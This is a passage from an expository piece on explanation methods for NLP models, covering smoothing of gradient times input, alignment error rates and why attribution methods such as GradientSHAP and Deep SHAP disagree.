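| Model | Standard Transformer with four heads | Transformer configured for a smaller data set |
| Smoothing | None | Average over 30 noisy copies |

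Smoothing can explain the gap, but the signs and the test set can't. Without smoothing, Ding and colleagues got 77.7%, about four points from Li and colleagues' result. That remaining difference could easily come from the models and their training data.

Tuning the noise on 30 of the test sentences can't account for a gain of 41 points. Smoothing with the same setting also reduced the alignment error rate (AER) from 69.1% to 29.7% for English-French and from 74.6% to 41.2% for Romanian-English. On the German-English model's own translations, measured against automatic alignment links, the AER fell from 76.7% to 26.6%.

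Smoothing helped the gradient norm less than the signed sum, probably because the signed sum adds large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. If a word's two terms are 3.0 and −2.9, its score is 0.1. A small error that turns −2.9 into −3.2 makes the score −0.2 and can send the word to the bottom of the ranking, while the sum of absolute values only rises from 5.9 to 6.2. Smoothing reduces such errors by averaging over noisy copies.

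The name "gradient times input" covers at least three procedures, including the unsigned version that Nourbakhsh and colleagues used, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

Smoothing also might not fix the method's poor fidelity score. On LSTMs, the plain version had an AER of 47.5%, only moderately worse than the gradient norm's 41.0%. Yet in the LSTM experiments of Li and colleagues, its perplexity was 154.9, compared with 8.1 for the gradient norm. These were different LSTMs, but nonlinearity specific to Transformers is probably not the whole problem. Computing the smoothed version's fidelity score would show whether smoothing helps.

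### Can only one method be right?

According to Neely and colleagues, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace introduced agreement as a test of explanations in 2019. They found that attention correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores and with the effect of leaving words out, and took this as evidence against attention. Taken further, the reasoning leads to a general argument:

1. Every attribution method is meant to rank the words by their contribution to the prediction.
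2. The methods give different rankings.
3. Each prediction has only one correct ranking.
4. Therefore, at most one method is right.

Neely and colleagues reject the third premise. They argue that a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful summaries of it. For example, when two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no answer to which word is more important. Similarly, in the three-word example, single deletions and integrated gradients gave opposite rankings, and both correctly described the model.

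Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't show which method is right, and all of them could still be wrong. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are correct either. GradientSHAP is based on integrated gradients, and the two had a τ of 0.97 on film-review sentences with the LSTM, so if one is misleading there, the other probably is too.

Explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things. This reason is convincing when someone can say what each method measures. For example, one method may measure the effect of deleting one word, while another divides the whole score among all the words. The reason fails when two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity.

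Gradient times input approximates prediction difference, so a disagreement between the two can be an error in the approximation. Suppose that gradient times input gives *glaube* a score of 0.02, but zeroing its embedding lowers the probability of *believe* by 0.584. The score may be exact as a slope at the original embedding, but it is an error for anyone who uses gradients as a faster way to estimate the effect of deleting the word.

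A similar objection applies to GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT. Both approximate Shapley values, which average each input's effect over many combinations of the others. For DistilBERT, the τ between the two methods ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. Neely and colleagues conclude only that researchers can't treat them as interchangeable. That seems too generous, because a given model, input and baseline have only one set of Shapley values, so two clearly different sets of estimates can't both be accurate. The low τ could still come mostly from words whose true values are close to zero, which is another reason to report top-k overlap as well.

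Saying that a score measures something different also explains nothing if nobody can interpret the score. An average of 48 attention weights is easy to compute, but it is hard to say what should happen to the translation if one word's average is 0.3 and another's is 0.1. Without such a prediction, no experiment could show that the score is wrong.

People who use an explanation usually have a particular question. If a translator wants to know whether *rapport* made a model write *il*, changing *rapport* and translating again is more relevant than checking which answer most methods give. Few practitioners seem to resolve disagreements in a principled way. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of the responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.
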